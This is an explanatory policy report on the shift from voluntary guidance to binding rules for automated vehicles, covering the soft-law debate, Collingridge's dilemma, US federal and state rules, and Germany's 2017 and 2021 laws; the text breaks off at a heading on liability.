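# When to move from voluntary guidance to binding rules for autonomous systems

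## What separates guidance from binding rules, and why is the timing hard?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. When such a system is new, governments often begin with voluntary guidance, which companies may ignore, and later turn part of it into binding rules. Automated vehicles offer a long record of that change, and governments now face the same choice over frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability developers have reached. Because a frontier model can write software, answer questions and operate other programs, an inspector cannot test it on a single task, as they could test a vehicle on driving.

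### Soft law and binding rules

Lawyers call voluntary guidance "soft law". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written much of the literature on it. His *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. These include professional guidelines, private technical standards, codes of conduct, certification schemes and partnerships between government and industry. His article for the Carnegie Council, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), describes a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI. Governments had set up more of them than companies or any other kind of body.

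A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaching it can lead to a penalty, an order or the loss of a permission. Its wording may hardly differ from a guideline's. Advice that manufacturers should record data from every crash becomes a binding rule when "should" becomes "must" and an agency gains the power to fine manufacturers that don't comply.

Binding rules vary widely in what they require, and the lightest is a duty to report. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards and orders recalls, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The order sets no requirements for vehicle design. Mandatory reporting or disclosure is also the first regulatory mechanism listed in NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

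A duty to run a safety process regulates more of a company's internal work. A law might, for example, require a developer to have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk. An inspector could then penalise a developer for lacking these procedures, even if nobody had been hurt. SAFE (2021), a US energy-security group, proposed a framework for automated vehicles that separated such process standards, which covered design, manufacture and testing, from performance standards.

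A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the company. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding US rules for vehicle design and performance, include many of these. One is Standard No. 127, on automatic emergency braking. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* reported that new vehicles would have to comply from September 2029, with a court case still pending.

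Under a permit system, a company may not act until an authority agrees. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself, and the vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" to get it. Many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force in early 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

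A company with only voluntary guidance to follow is still subject to general law. People it injures can sue, consumer protection law forbids it to deceive buyers, and a vehicle regulator can demand a recall. The Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* (2018), an essay in favour of soft law, predicted that such a mixture of guidelines, recalls and lawsuits would govern driverless cars. The choice is therefore whether to add a specific duty to these general ones, and what kind.

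### The levels of driving automation

Much vehicle regulation depends on whether a person or a machine is driving. The common vocabulary comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 1, a feature helps with steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must supervise whenever it is on, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, does the whole driving task. The top three levels differ in what happens when the system reaches its limits. A Level 3 system may request that the human take over, and it depends on a response. Within set conditions, a Level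 4 system needs no human response. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

For a non-specialist, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide, explains that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. The levels describe the role the maker designed the system for, regardless of what the driver actually does. In an example from SAE International, someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. A maker can therefore keep a product below Level 3, and outside any rule that starts there, by designing it for constant supervision, even if customers supervise it poorly.

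Automatic emergency braking falls outside SAE's scale of driving automation because it intervenes for a moment instead of taking over driving for a sustained period. So a country can have a binding standard for automatic braking but none for automated driving. The scale is itself soft law, since SAE publishes it as a recommended practice.

### Allowed unless forbidden, or forbidden unless approved

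How a binding rule affects an industry depends on the legal system. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the applicable standards and may then sell them without an authority's approval. Under European type approval, an authority must verify that a vehicle type complies before anyone may market it.

The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' lobby, calls the US system "trust-but verify". It notes that NHTSA can take a new car from any dealer's lot, test it and seek fines if it fails, and argues that many manufacturers find this system stricter than Europe's. A review for the European Commission, however, found no support for copying the US model, which it associated with greater uncertainty, more checks after sale and a higher risk of litigation.

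Whether a new binding rule restricts automated driving or permits it depends on whether the vehicles are already allowed by default. In the United States, the FMVSS set a minimum threshold of performance, as NHTSA describes them. NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a study from a US highway research programme, says no specific federal barrier prevents the sale of a highly automated vehicle that meets them and has a conventional design. Such a vehicle is therefore allowed unless a new federal rule restricts it. In Europe, the vehicles are forbidden until an authority approves them, and binding instruments make that approval possible. The ETSC comparison lists two of these instruments, one for automated lane keeping and one for three uses of fully automated vehicles, and lists "None" for the United States. This difference does not show that Europe has restricted the technology more.

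Delay also has opposite effects in the two systems. When regulators are slow, self-certification leaves unproven vehicles in traffic, while type approval keeps them out, including good ones. Complaints that regulators acted too late are therefore about safety under self-certification, but under type approval they may well come from industry.

Even when no rule forbids a product, a company can be unsure whether to sell it. Audi announced a car with a Level 3 feature and then withheld that feature from American buyers, although it was legal to sell. The Mercatus Center attributed the decision to uncertainty about what federal and state authorities might do next. If that is right, a binding rule can encourage sales even where companies can legally sell without one.

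### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He observed that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms exist or are coming and still be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

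Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the effects are obvious and the car is very hard to change. He argued that this happens because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses a political obstacle as well, which is that by then some groups have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

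Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help, and instead advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy, a philosopher, found a gap in this advice. Keeping options open costs money, and early in a technology's development nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, since no one knew there was anything to monitor. Croy's answer was that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the first cars had been, and many technologies fall somewhere between having unknown effects and having well-understood ones.

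The historical record partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of fairly successful control over pollution, aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that the dilemma is real but seldom paralysing. Many new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as emissions that chemists already understand. In aviation and nuclear power the risks were harder to calculate, but engineers could build in layers of protection, and a small number of competent organisations ran the systems. Even so, control usually came late. The article counts late control as a success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It predicts more difficulty with risks whose causes are newly discovered and with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined.

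Automated vehicles are on the easier side of this divide in one respect, because the main harm is crashes, which governments have counted for generations. Much less is known about how often software will cause crashes, and what kinds. Whether governments should wait to find out depends on what harm the delay would do and how much they would learn from it.

### The pacing problem

Collingridge's difficulty would remain even if a legislature could act overnight. The "pacing problem" is a separate difficulty, that technology changes faster than the law can. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) gathered the evidence for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter compared the exponential growth of computing power and biological knowledge with signs that legislatures, agencies and courts had been slowing down. As a result, some technologies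 are subject to obsolete rules and others to none.

One of Marchant's examples shows that slowness is only part of the problem. The US Congress tied a set of legal requirements to a particular ozone standard, but the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd. Several of the remedies Marchant proposes address laws written as if circumstances won't change. They include sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, and mandatory periodic reviews. Others, such as expedited rulemaking, are meant to speed up the process.

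Writing rules faster would narrow the gap between technology and law that concerns Marchant, but it would not solve Collingridge's problem, which is that regulators know too little about a technology's effects early on. The two problems therefore need different solutions, and acting sooner may ease the first while worsening the second.

### The case for soft law and the case against it

Guidance appeals to governments because it seems to ease both problems at once. It is quick, which is the reason NHTSA gave in 2016 for issuing its federal policy on automated vehicles as guidance instead of a rule. It is also flexible. Marchant argues that authorities can try several schemes at the same time and revise them without formal rulemaking. In Collingridge's terms, a guideline is a decision that is easy to correct. Guidance can also cross borders, because it isn't tied to a territory or a legal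 authority that must enact it. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, see the same advantage in international technical standards, though they warn that participation fees can exclude those who cannot pay.

The standard objection to voluntary guidance is that nobody has to comply. Marchant, who favours soft law as the best instrument available in practice, acknowledges this and the problems that follow. Responsible companies comply and others don't, so guidance may have the least effect where the danger is greatest. The language is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance. Companies can use a code as whitewash, and even an honest code reassures the public less than regulation does. Marchant reported that about two-thirds of the 634 AI programmes in the database had no public mechanism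 for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

Outsiders can partly enforce voluntary guidance. Leading journals refuse stem cell papers from researchers who have not followed the agreed standards, and insurers can decline to cover a company that ignores a guideline. Courts may also come to use an established code to judge whether a company took reasonable care. But these pressures work best where compliance brings a company some benefit, such as a better reputation or products that are compatible with those of other companies. Marchant concedes that they are weaker where following the guideline would hurt profits. The argument for a binding duty is strongest in those cases.

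Another drawback of voluntary schemes is that they let companies keep their failures to themselves. Regulators usually delay binding rules in order to learn, but they learn little from companies that don't have to disclose what went wrong. A duty to report failures addresses this while leaving the product's design almost entirely open, so it is the binding rule most consistent with Collingridge's advice.

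Some writers treat guidance as a draft for later law. The Federation of American Scientists compares soft law to sandcastles and hard law to skyscrapers, and wants governments to experiment with soft law while working deliberately towards enforcement. Others doubt that the choice is so stark. In *The Hard Law-Soft Law Nexus*, Marchant, Martins and Gupta (2026) expect every technology to be governed by a mixture of the two.

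In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that law should not try to keep up with technology. Dickinson says premature rules lock in early designs and protect established firms, and that officials cannot know enough to write them well. One example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking statute from the 1980s. Prosecutors came to read it so broadly that using a false name on Facebook could have been a crime, according to the Supreme Court in 2021. The Court rejected that reading by six votes to three, after decades of disagreement in the lower courts. Dickinson also argues that agencies turn to guidance because rulemaking has become so laborious, and that this makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. Dickinson would rather leave most new problems to the general law of contract, injury and fraud, which judges can adapt case by case.

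The history of the hacking statute shows the risk of writing detailed prohibitions early. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report crashes, which locks in no design and can lapse if it proves useless. Judge-made law also has a timing problem, because courts generally hear injury claims after the injury has happened. That delay may be tolerable for a defective car, because the maker can pay compensation and recall the other cars, but it works poorly for harms too large or too sudden for a company to repair.

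## How did the United States move from guidance towards binding rules for automated vehicles?

The United States had binding law that covered automated vehicles before it had any policy on them. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to recall vehicles or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Incident Reporting* (2026), automated driving systems and driver assistance count as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Act. Manufacturers must therefore recall dangerous driving software just as they would a faulty brake. NHTSA does not have to show that the vehicle broke a standard, which matters because no federal standard for automated driving exists.

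Recalls are enforceable, but they come only after NHTSA has learned of a problem, investigated it and concluded that it is a defect, all while the vehicles are on the road. A recall also addresses one fault in one company's product, so other developers learn little from it about how well their own systems must drive. Federal officials tried for five years to fill that gap with guidance.

### Guidance from 2016 to 2020

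In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, published the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. Its main element was a 15-point Safety Assessment, which was intended to set clear expectations for manufacturers, according to METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT issues policy for testing, deployment of automated vehicles* (2016). The points included how a system detects objects, what it does when it fails, cybersecurity, privacy and ethics. NHTSA asked companies to send it a letter explaining how they had dealt with each one. The letters were voluntary, but the policy raised the possibility of making them mandatory later. It also discussed powers that NHTSA lacked and might seek from Congress, including approval of automated vehicles before sale, which would have moved the United States some way towards European type approval.

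A year later, under a new administration, the department replaced this policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*. The new document had 12 points and dropped privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. It invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" instead of sending a letter to the regulator, and made clear that NHTSA could not compel them to do so. It also left out the earlier ideas for new federal powers. The 2016 policy had treated guidance partly as a draft of later rules, but the new one treated voluntary disclosure as sufficient for the time being.

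The next documents widened the guidance, but companies still faced no penalty for ignoring it. *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018) extended it to lorries, buses and other transport, and announced that the department would no longer assume that the "driver" in its rules had to be human. *Automated Vehicles 4.0* (2020) set out principles for agencies across the federal government. A Comprehensive Plan then built on those principles. Connected Automated Driving's *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* lists the plan's goals as promoting transparency, modernising regulation and preparing the transport system.

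NHTSA took a formal step towards a standard in November 2020, when it issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. Such a notice asks for comments before an agency proposes a rule, and it binds nobody, including the agency. NHTSA asked how a framework could "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving systems while leaving developers room to innovate. At the time, no vehicle with such a system was on sale to the public, and the agency thought wide deployment was probably years away (Stone, 2020, *USDOT seeks public comment on automated driving systems*). In Collingridge's terms, a rule would have been easy to impose at that point but very hard to write. NHTSA did not follow the notice with a proposed standard.

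### Why Congress failed in 2017 and 2018

Congress had meanwhile tried to make part of the guidance compulsory. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have required developers to file the kind of safety assessment that NHTSA's guidance left voluntary. In return, the industry would have gained protection from state rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. It would also have gained a higher limit on exemptions from existing standards, rising in stages from 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer to 100,000.

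A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it. Several Democratic senators objected that it would displace state rules before any federal safety standard existed to replace them. Trial lawyers and consumer groups wanted a guarantee that companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep injured people out of court. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which made a permissive bill harder to defend. Supporters tried but failed to attach a revised version to year-end legislation in December 2018, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

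The objectors complained that the bills would have removed state authority at once but given NHTSA years to write replacement rules. Few opposed binding federal rules as such. The same disagreement over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has returned with the 2026 bills.

### State permits

NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles and equipment, while states control licensing, registration and traffic law. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that federal policy still upheld this division in September 2026. Where a federal standard exists, a state may not set a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Because no federal standard covers automated driving, states have been able to decide who may operate driverless vehicles and on what terms.

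California has required permits since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering vehicles to the public. The rules for the last two took effect in April 2018. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Permit holders must report collisions within ten days, and the state can suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. From 2018, a developer needed the state's permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco, while publishing NHTSA's self-assessment remained voluntary.

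Texas began at the other extreme, with a 2017 law that let driverless vehicles use the roads without a special permit if they carried insurance and a recording device and could obey traffic law. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature passed a new law, which the state began to apply in 2026, requiring companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they operate commercially without a human driver. A company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails, and it must supply a plan for emergency responders. The department can suspend or revoke the authorisation.

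Texas relies mainly on companies' own declarations, while California examines companies in stages, so the two permits require very different amounts of work. Both are binding, because operating without one is unlawful. The change in Texas is more informative because its legislature had deliberately chosen light regulation, yet still wanted the power to take an operator off the road once commercial services were expanding.

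Other states have taken a variety of approaches with little guidance from NHTSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Driverless lorries have prompted more state rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as the lorries moved from testing into service. A developer that works in several states has to meet several sets of conditions, and this "patchwork" is now one of the industry's main reasons for wanting a federal rule.

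### The Standing General Order

Until 2021 NHTSA had no reliable way of finding out about crashes that involved automation. It heard of them from news reports, police referrals or companies that chose to get in touch, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency could make only limited use of its recall power without knowing what had gone wrong, so in June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, the first binding federal duty written specifically for vehicle automation.

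NHTSA needed no new statute for this because the 1966 Act already allowed it to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions" by order. It also avoided the slow process of writing a regulation, which is largely why it could impose a binding duty while the rest of federal policy was still voluntary. Companies that fail to report face civil penalties. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash.

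Only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named in the order and served with it must report crashes, and in March 2026 there were 106 of them. A crash counts if it happened on a publicly accessible US road and the system was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second margin stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The reporting requirements depend on the type of system and the severity of the crash.

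| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Lesser property damage, if the company expects it to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

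NHTSA set a stricter reporting duty for automated driving systems because it reasoned that they have more control over the vehicle. If a company later learns something materially new about a crash, such as whether the system was in use, it must update its report by the 15th of the following month.

These are the terms of the 2025 version. The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update ten days after they learned of the crash. NHTSA's 2023 amendment mainly extended the order. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and in March 2023 that office approved another three years of crash reports.

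The 2025 amendment changed more. NHTSA announced it in April, and companies began reporting under it in June. The amendment extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring companies to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they hold different information, and a company with nothing to report no longer has to file a monthly form saying so. NHTSA calculated that cutting whole categories of paperwork saved companies 5,639 hours a year. It estimated the remaining burden at 19,208 hours across the industry, including about two hours for each new crash report.

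Whether this weakened the order depends on what the missing reports would have shown. NHTSA maintains that most crashes reportable under the earlier versions remain reportable, and that those it dropped had rarely led to follow-up. The order has remained useful for enforcement. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's contacts with reporting companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of the developer Avride after reviewing footage and crash reports from Texas, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

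NHTSA can narrow or withdraw the order much more easily than it could repeal a regulation, and it needs new clearance every three years to keep collecting the reports. The agency asked for the next extension in March 2026 and is also drafting a rule to write the reporting requirements into its regulations. A future administration would then have to consult the public and give reasons that could survive a challenge in court before dropping them.

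### The 2025 framework and the planned performance standard

In April 2025 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, announced an AV Framework to protect safety on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. The framework itself creates no duties. Under it, NHTSA kept the Standing General Order, as AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* noted, and began to widen exemptions and revise standards that assume a human driver. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that the previous administration had proposed.

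The larger change came on 10 March 2026, when NHTSA announced that it would write performance requirements for automated driving systems. It expects the work to produce one or more Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Unlike the crash-reporting order, these would set a legal minimum for how well a system drives, and a vehicle that did not meet it could not lawfully go on sale.

The Safety Act requires such a standard to meet the need for motor vehicle safety, to be practicable and to use objective terms. Objectivity matters because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they must be able to work out whether they comply. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. A rule that systems must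 drive as safely as a careful human would probably fail the objectivity requirement, since two engineers could apply it to the same car and disagree.

NHTSA's approach is to break driving down into "behavioral competencies" and attach a repeatable test to each, according to its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda. Examples might be the behaviors at issue in the Avride investigation. Covington reports that NHTSA was examining how the system changed lanes, responded to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and dealt with stationary objects partly blocking the lane. Much of the testing equipment is still under development. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described research on simulation, independent trip recorders, and augmented reality that mixes virtual and physical objects on a test track.

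The agenda listed October 2026 as the target date for an advance notice and no legal deadline for the rule. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency must take comments on the advance notice, then propose a rule, take comments again and issue a final version. Companies usually get some years to comply after that, and the agency can postpone the compliance date. NHTSA completed a rule on seat belt warnings in early 2025, with the first requirements due in September 2026, then postponed them to September 2028 after manufacturers asked for more time. So even if Morrison meets his target, the standard may not bind anyone until about 2030.

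NHTSA also issued an advance notice in 2020, so it is repeating a procedural step, but it is now in a better position. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, the Standing General Order has produced five years of crash reports, and NHTSA has publicly committed to issuing a binding standard.

The regulatory agenda classes the planned standard as "deregulatory", although it would be the first federal rule on how automated vehicles must drive. The classification helps NHTSA because a 2025 executive order, as Covington explains, requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. The standard could also reduce the total number of rules companies face. According to the agenda entry, developers must "navigate a patchwork of State laws", and a federal standard would displace any state standard on the same aspect of performance. Any reduction would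 depend on how broadly NHTSA wrote the standard, and states would keep their control over licensing and traffic law.

Work on guidance has continued alongside the rulemaking. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International, to support the performance standard. On the same day, it announced a public docket for updating the 2017 guidance (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). The docket covers safety management systems, remote assistance, dealings with emergency responders and what a vehicle should do after a crash.

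In September the U.S. Department of Transportation followed with *America Leads* (2026), a strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. It replaces the department's policy statements since 2016 and, like them, creates no binding obligations. The department nevertheless promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

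The department seems to think that some items on its list need more than guidance. In a letter to Congress on 22 July, Duffy asked for mandatory safety management systems, days before NHTSA opened its docket on voluntary guidance about the same subject. The planned standard does not cover driver assistance. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 systems. NHTSA had not responded by the summer.

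### The bills of 2026

In his letter, Duffy also asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority", under which federal law could override state rules. The request revives the dispute that helped to defeat the earlier bills, although the department now also wants mandatory safety processes.

Several bills would create binding duties. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and would allow developers to remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would require NHTSA to review its standards every four years and decide exemption requests within a year. Neither had become law when Covington surveyed them in the summer.

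A narrower bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, builds on a July letter from NHTSA to developers about vehicles that obstruct emergency crews. The letter set no standard. Under the bill, as Fischer describes it, operators would need a hotline that responds within 30 seconds, and vehicles would have two minutes to comply with an order to avoid an area. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards, and violations would carry civil penalties.

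The bill that has advanced furthest concerns lorries. The BUILD America 250 Act would authorise $580 billion for transport over five years, according to the National Association of Counties, or NACo (2026). It would also set federal safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles, require incident reporting, and require a human aboard automated school buses and automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates commercial lorries and buses, would enforce these requirements and could override certain state rules. The industry has largely supported the bill. It has no similar rules for cars because a different House committee oversees NHTSA, so driverless lorries could face binding federal rules before driverless taxis do.

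The House transport committee approved the bill in May 2026, with only one member of each party voting against it (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, then postponed the full House vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Senators blamed their own delay on the number of committees that share responsibility for the bill (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). The existing transport law was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress extended it to 11 December, by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026).

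In November the Democrats won control of the next House. Campaigners asked them to abandon the bill, partly because they think it would put untested automated vehicles on the roads sooner. Rick Larsen, who co-sponsored it and will probably chair the committee, replied that he would not start from scratch because "we just don't have the time", Wilson reported. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Larsen will have to reintroduce the provisions on driverless lorries.

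## Why did Germany legislate before driverless vehicles were in service?

Germany passed two laws on automated vehicles while Congress failed to pass one. The 2017 law covers Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and the 2021 law covers driverless Level 4 vehicles. Neither kind was in regular service on German roads when parliament voted, so legislators had no performance record to consult.

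### The ethics rules and the 2017 amendment

Germany also produced guidance, but published it alongside the first law instead of years before it. In 2016 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an Ethics Commission of legal scholars, scientists and representatives of industry and the churches, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules on 20 June 2017 in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The amended Road Traffic Act took effect the next day, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017). The government had introduced the bill for that amendment in February, so it had not waited to see how the guidance worked.

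According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the rules put human life before property. They forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It must always be clear whether the human or the computer is driving, and the vehicle must record which. Drivers should decide whether to pass on their vehicle's data.

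These rules were not binding, though in August 2017 the cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). Two of them became law in 2021. A Level 4 vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The government credited the commission for both provisions.

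The 2017 amendment dealt with whether a driver could look away from the road without being negligent. Carmakers were developing systems that would make this technically possible, but the law was unclear. The federal government's 2021 evaluation, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren*, describes the aim as legal certainty for consumers and the car industry.

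Under the amendment, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take back control without culpable delay. The driver must take over when the system signals for it, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The system must comply with traffic law, let the driver override it at any time, and give enough warning before handing over. The car must store its position and the times when the system was driving or prompted the driver to take over, so that investigators can work out who was in control.

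The law also required an automated function to meet an international technical rule that applied in Germany or have an exemption under EU approval law, which delayed the law's practical effect. No such rule existed until UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in January 2021, and no manufacturer had used the exemption by then. For more than three years, the law allowed drivers to look away from the road while using an automated function, but nobody sold a car in which they could legally do so.

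### How the 2021 act works

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the second law on 20 May 2021 (vote recorded in Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The government's bill and attached reasons give the fullest account of how the law was meant to work (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). Parliament changed some details, but the law in force has the same structure.

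Before a driverless vehicle may carry passengers or goods, its manufacturer needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). To get one, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle can drive itself within a defined area, obey traffic law and detect when it reaches its limits. When it does, or when it loses its radio link, it must enter a "minimal risk condition" by turning on its hazard lights and stopping in the safest place it can find. The manufacturer must also assess the risks, prove that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack for as long as it operates, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements.

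The government admitted that the KBA could not yet test some of the technical requirements, because the UN was still writing the relevant rules. For a transitional period, it would accept the manufacturer's declaration on those points, to avoid slowing the technology down. Germany's approval system therefore began with an element of the self-certification that American manufacturers use.

The vehicle's keeper, the person or company running it, then proposes an operating area, and the authority responsible under state law decides whether to approve it. The authority might reject a route with ungated level crossings, for example, if the vehicle cannot handle them. The statute does not specify what an area must look like, because the government wanted to allow many kinds. In 2024 the transport ministry published an assessment guide to help the states decide consistently. The guide is only a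 recommendation, so Germany now uses soft law to fill in the details of a binding rule. Once the authority approves the area, the keeper registers the vehicle like any other.

Each vehicle also needs a "technical supervisor", a named person who can switch off the automated driving from outside and approve unusual manoeuvres. The government insisted on a person rather than an institution so that a company's internal organisation could not interfere with the supervisor's duties. The supervisor need not watch constantly and may look after several vehicles. If a crashed car blocks the lane, for instance, the vehicle stops and proposes driving round it on the wrong side of the road, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The vehicle must not carry out any instruction from the supervisor that would endanger people. Germany created the role partly because the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic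 requires that a person be able to deactivate the system.

The keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, software version, weather and commands sent from outside. It must do so when the supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, when operations are disrupted, and in conflicts such as accidents and near-accidents. The KBA and the state authority can demand the data when they need it for oversight, and the KBA may give non-personal data to universities and other public researchers. Unlike the American crash-reporting order, the German storage duty covers near-accidents, which can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

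If an authority withdraws a vehicle's permit or the approval of its operating area, the decision takes effect at once, even if the company appeals. The act also moved responsibility for testing permits from the states to the KBA. A test vehicle needs no approved operating area, but someone on site must monitor it constantly.

The act left much of the technical detail to an ordinance known by its German initials, AFGBV. It sets out how companies apply for permits and operating areas, and what the authorities must check. The cabinet adopted the ordinance in February 2022, according to a parliamentary question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Autonomes Fahren in Deutschland*, and the final version dates from June 2022.

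The government expected these duties to cost business about €10.8 million a year, with manufacturers bearing about €300,000 and commercial keepers the rest. It assumed that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

### Who is liable

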